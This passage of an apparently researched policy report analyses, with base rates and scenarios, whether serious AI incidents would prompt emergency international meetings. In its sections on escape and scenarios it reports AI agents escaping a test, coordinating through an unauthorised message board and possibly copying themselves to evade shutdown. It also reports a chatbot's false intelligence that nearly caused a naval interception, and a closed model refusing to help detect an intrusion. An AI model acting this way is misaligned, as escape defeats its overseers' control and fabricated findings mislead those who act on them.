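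The objection is strong against an agency that licenses or inspects models but weaker against a duty to report accidents. The 1986 convention imposed such a duty without giving anyone control over national reactors. Reporting rules could still expand, which is the kind of drift Kratsios has warned about. Yet his government announced the incident channel with China two days after he repeated its opposition to global control at the Council.

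An agreement modelled on the notification convention, with no inspectors or new agency, therefore probably has the best chance of American support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Miami summit in mid-December, where they could decide what counts as a serious incident and who must answer the call.

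## Would a more harmful AI incident bring an emergency meeting?

An AI incident that visibly killed people in a country at peace would probably bring an emergency meeting within days. Disruption to services, even across many countries, probably would not lead to one unless the company responsible could not stop its own system. These predictions are inferred from cyberattacks, physical incidents and accidents, because no AI incident outside a war has yet been harmful enough to test them.

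### What a record of zeros can prove

There is no public record of an emergency meeting over any of the nine major cyberattacks considered here: those on Estonia, Georgia, Costa Rica, Albania and Poland's energy system, plus WannaCry, NotPetya, SolarWinds and Viasat.

Suppose that every such attack has the same chance, p, of leading to an emergency meeting, independently of the others. The chance that none of n attacks leads to one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 28 percent for nine attacks. A rate above 28 percent is therefore hard to believe, but the record does not show that the rate is close to zero. If the true rate were one in five, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that none of the nine attacks led to a meeting.

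Laplace's rule gives a best estimate instead of an upper limit. It assumes that, before any cases are counted, every rate between zero and 100 percent is equally likely. After s meetings in n cases, the estimated chance of a meeting in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For no meetings in nine cases, that is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Both figures depend on which cases one counts.

| Cases counted | Emergency meetings | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule |
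|---|---|---|---|
| Nine cyberattacks | 0 of 9 | 28% | 9% |
| The same, plus three disinformation campaigns | 0 of 12 | 22% | 7% |
| Nine cyberattacks, plus the exploding devices in Lebanon | 1 of 10 | 39% | 17% |
| Seven AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 | 0 of 7 | 35% | 11% |

Counting the 2024 explosions as a cyberattack, as Lebanon described them, nearly doubles the Laplace estimate. With so few cases, the classification of this disputed one affects the estimate more than the choice of formula does.

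The cases are also not independent. Governments accused Russia in six of the nine cyberattacks, and the same few allies decided how to respond to most of them. Three of the attacks happened within five months in 2022. Each time a victim did not ask for a meeting, the next victim had more reason to think that governments do not meet over cyberattacks. Because the cases are connected, they provide less evidence than nine independent ones would. If they provide only as much as four, the upper bound rises to 53 percent.

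This dependence also means that the rate could change suddenly, since one successful request over a cyberattack might encourage others.

A bigger problem is that the figures apply only to incidents like those in the sample. Investigators have not traced a death to any of the nine attacks, so the sample does not show how governments respond to a lethal one. The seven physical incidents compared earlier do not show this either, because all of them were chosen for having led to meetings. Predictions about a worse AI incident therefore have to rest mainly on reasoning, above all about whether the harm would be physical and visible, and whether a government would want a meeting and know how to get one.

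### The case that AI incidents will become routine

AI incidents mostly begin inside private companies, which hold the records and can often stop the system, so governments can ask the company for answers. The Security Council is poorly suited to such cases, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation argues.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion supports this view. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called it the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about. Yet within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the loudest argument was about American policy on models that anyone can download, and ambassadors had no part in it. Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, and many of them had just urged the US government not to ban open models. They pointed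 out that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese open model to detect the intrusion, after a closed model refused to help.

Allies also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the country where the company is based. A government that took an American company's failure to the Security Council would give Russia and China a chance to criticise the United States in public. Australia had the best grounds for complaint in 2026, and its prime minister complained to OpenAI. France brought American companies before the Council, but in a scheduled briefing where their chief executives could present their proposals.

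Opposition within the Council would also discourage requests for a meeting. The Stimson Center notes that UN members disagree over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. The NYU center says the permanent members developing military AI will resist attempts to regulate it.

People may also become less alarmed by AI incidents as they recur, as seems to have happened with hacking. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that few people cared when an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. But Biddle also describes a "global panic" over that summer's loss-of-control incidents, which suggests that people had not grown used to AI incidents in general. Governments' interest in AI was also still rising. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026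 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

The arguments about companies and allies are therefore better supported than the argument about dulled alarm. But they apply mainly to accidents at Western companies, and much less to a state using AI to attack another state.

### The case that AI will break the pattern

Yoshua Bengio made the main argument for treating AI differently when he briefed the Council in September. He said that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced AI, which he said include catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (Xinhua). He warned that "The dangers are real and imminent" (Stanciuc). Sam Altman told the same meeting that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz).

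If they are right, an emergency meeting would be easier to get after a serious AI incident than after most cyberattacks. Deaths would create public pressure, and the survey experiments on lethal cyberattacks suggest that a lack of such pressure is a large part of why cyberattacks rarely lead to meetings. Harm in many countries would give many governments a reason to ask for one. Rivals would also have a common interest, because a model that had escaped its developer's control could harm the developer's own country as easily as any other. In a conventional dispute, by contrast, one side usually gains from keeping the subject off the agenda.

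States quickly agreed on a treaty after Chernobyl, which fits this reasoning. The US-China channel for AI incidents is a smaller sign of the same shared interest.

Large-scale harm gives governments a reason to meet. But COVID-19 is the best evidence against the idea that a more harmful AI incident would bring an emergency meeting. The pandemic threatened both the United States and China, yet their quarrel over who was to blame slowed the Security Council's response. An AI incident would probably start the same argument.

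Bengio, Altman and Amodei were also arguing for rules, not predicting when ambassadors would meet. Their warnings support the view that a worse incident is possible, but they don't show whether governments would respond to it urgently.

### The case that governments will meet elsewhere

A third view is that governments would need to talk urgently but would do so outside the UN. Leaders have done this before. G20 leaders held their video summit on COVID-19 two weeks before the Security Council first discussed it, and the leaders who met in Bali over the missile that hit Przewodów were mostly from the G7.

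The Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy as moving on three levels at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on incidents, and the UN's newer processes open to all members. American policy makes the smaller forums more likely to handle an emergency, though the Center does not predict which would. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

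China's habits suggest the same. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), a specialist named Zhao says China seems to use bilateral channels for private, substantive exchanges and multilateral forums for publicity. When it is worried about escalation, it typically prefers direct, private communication, and it often turns to intermediaries if no direct channel exists.

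Crisis channels between the United States and China have a poor record. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the defence telephone link during House speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident in 2023. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow for software agents that can act thousands of times in a few days. Its operators also lack the expertise to explain an AI failure.

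The new AI channel could avoid some of these faults, but much of it is still undefined. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend regular talks modelled on the U.S.-China military maritime consultations, which deal with encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. They argue that such arrangements last when officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see a practical benefit. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

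If this view is right, the most important talks after an AI incident might never appear on the response ladder, because a warning passed between officials is not an emergency meeting. Other affected countries would be left out of those talks, and some would probably ask for a meeting of their own.

### Four scenarios

Everything in the following table is inference. The probabilities are rough judgements, informed by the base rates but not calculated from them. Each prediction is the most likely outcome, and the last column gives the result that would show it was wrong.

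| Scenario | Likely highest step | Chance of an emergency meeting | Who would ask, and where | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state's AI-enabled attack on a power grid, without deaths | 4: scheduled discussion | About 1 in 4 | The victim, at a regular NATO or EU meeting | An emergency meeting over the blackout |
| A company's agents disrupt services in many countries, and the company stops them within days | 4: scheduled discussion | About 1 in 5 | France or the United Kingdom, at the Security Council | An emergency meeting after the company had regained control |
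| An AI-assisted attack that kills ten or more people in a country at peace | 5: emergency meeting | About 4 in 5 | The victim, at the Security Council, and at NATO if it is a member | No emergency meeting within two weeks of officials confirming an attack |
| An AI failure in a military crisis, discovered before anyone uses force | None in public | Under 1 in 10 | Nobody | An emergency meeting over the near miss |
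| An AI failure in a military crisis that leads to a mistaken attack on another state | 5: emergency meeting | About 3 in 4 | The state that was hit, at the Security Council | No emergency meeting within two weeks of the attack |

### A blackout without deaths

The nearest real case is the attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025, which caused no blackout, whereas this scenario includes one.

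A blackout would be more visible than any of the nine cyberattacks, so the estimated chance of a meeting is well above the 9 percent from Laplace's rule. After one, a prime minister would also find it hard to describe a successful attack as a successful defence, as Donald Tusk did in January 2026.

Other reasons for restraint would remain. Engineers would restore the power, allied specialists would help without a formal request, and governments would probably take months to agree on the culprit. The blackout would also have to be short for nobody to die, because a long one in winter would endanger people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. A short blackout would probably end before ambassadors could meet.

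The attackers' use of AI would probably make little difference to whether governments held an emergency meeting. AI might let fewer people attack more sites at once, but a government facing a blackout has the same problem whether a person or a program opened the circuit breakers. If governments did meet, the number of sites hit or the fear of a second attack would explain it better than the use of AI.

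The chance of a meeting also depends on which country is attacked. Poland or Estonia would be more likely than most allies to invoke Article 4, since both have done so before. If the attack accompanied a war, as the Viasat attack did, governments might meet within hours, but the meeting would be about the war.

### Agents that disrupt services in many countries

Suppose an AI company's agents escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and interfere with payment systems and hospital bookings in twenty countries. An accident with ordinary software gives some idea of how governments might respond. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The company admitted the mistake and issued a fix the same day. There is no public record of an emergency meeting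 of the Security Council, NATO or the G7 over the outage.

If the AI company could stop its agents as quickly, governments would probably respond similarly. Regulators would demand information, the European Commission might open an investigation, and France or the United Kingdom might arrange a Security Council briefing weeks later. This case best fits the first position, that such incidents become routine.

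The company might not be able to stop the agents. They might copy themselves to new computers and hide, which a faulty update does not do. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the intrusion for several days. A company can shut off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if people can download the model, finding and deleting every copy is almost impossible.

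If the disruption were still spreading after a week, an emergency meeting would become more likely than not, because governments would need to make decisions together, such as whether to disconnect networks or order data centres to shut down. The G20 would be a more plausible place to meet than the G7, because the United States is due to chair the G7 in 2027 and might be slow to call a meeting about an American company. This second prediction would be wrong if disruption continued for two weeks in ten or more countries without any unscheduled meeting of ministers, leaders or ambassadors.

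If the agents came from a Chinese company, the United States would have much less reason to resist a Council meeting and might request one itself. China would then probably object to the Council taking up the incident, as it objected to American attempts to include the origin of COVID-19 in a Council resolution. A meeting would be easier to call, but the Council would have more trouble agreeing on a text.

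### An attack that kills

Suppose attackers used AI agents to take over a chemical plant's controls and release a toxic gas that killed thirty people in a nearby town. This scenario comes closest to meeting the conditions under which physical incidents have led to emergency meetings. The harm would be visible, voters in the victim country would be angry, and governments would know the procedure from the Salisbury poisoning.

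The victim would probably ask for a Council meeting even without proof of who was responsible. A NATO member would probably also request Article 4 consultations. The allies would be unlikely to invoke Article 5 in the first two weeks, because they would first need good evidence of who had directed the attack. If they did invoke it that quickly, step five's prediction would also be wrong, in the other direction.

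The second position predicts a meeting here, but more because of the deaths than the AI. A similar attack by human hackers alone would probably bring the same response. AI might still affect the discussion, because ministers would want to know whether other groups could now do the same.

Three exceptions lower the estimate. Deaths in an existing war may not lead to a separate meeting, and the reported killing of three Ukrainians by an autonomous Russian drone in August 2026 did not. A government may be unable to complain with confidence about deaths that investigators cannot clearly trace to an attack, such as the patient's death in Düsseldorf. A government might also treat an attack by its own citizens as a crime for its police.

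The response to a biological attack would be harder to predict, because an engineered disease might look like a natural outbreak for weeks, and health agencies would respond first. The two-week test applies only from the day a government announces that the release was deliberate. Before that, the slow responses to Ebola and COVID-19 would be a better guide than the response to the Salisbury poisoning.

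### An AI failure during a military crisis

This scenario has already nearly happened. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

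American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. This account is CNN's, as summarised in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). One of CNN's sources said that the analyst's report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

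The public learned of the episode in September, months after it happened, and there is no sign that any government asked for a meeting about it. Other near misses would probably also pass without a meeting. A military that stops its own mistake in time has good reason to keep quiet. The other side may never find out, and even if it did, it would have no damage to show the Council.

If American forces had boarded the ship, or sunk it, China would probably have gone to the Security Council within days. The best precedent is the 1999 embassy bombing, which killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had relied on faulty information about the target. China did not answer the hotline, but it asked for a Council meeting, and the Council met within about a day.

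That case only partly fits Zhao's account of China's habits. China did use the multilateral forum for publicity, but at first it also refused to talk privately. The third position may therefore be too optimistic about direct channels in the first hours of a crisis, when each side suspects the other of acting on purpose. By contrast, the two governments settled the 2001 Hainan collision, which killed a Chinese pilot, through diplomats and do not appear to have taken it to the Council. This is one reason the estimated chance of a meeting is three in four and not higher.

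Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. If they are right, a conflict could grow before ambassadors met. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason. Messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, according to an essay in Lawfare.

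The agreement between Trump and Xi on keeping humans involved in military decisions would not have prevented the mistake over the ship. A human analyst asked the question and sent the report, and human officers prepared the operation. People also noticed the error, but only because they checked the source of the intelligence.
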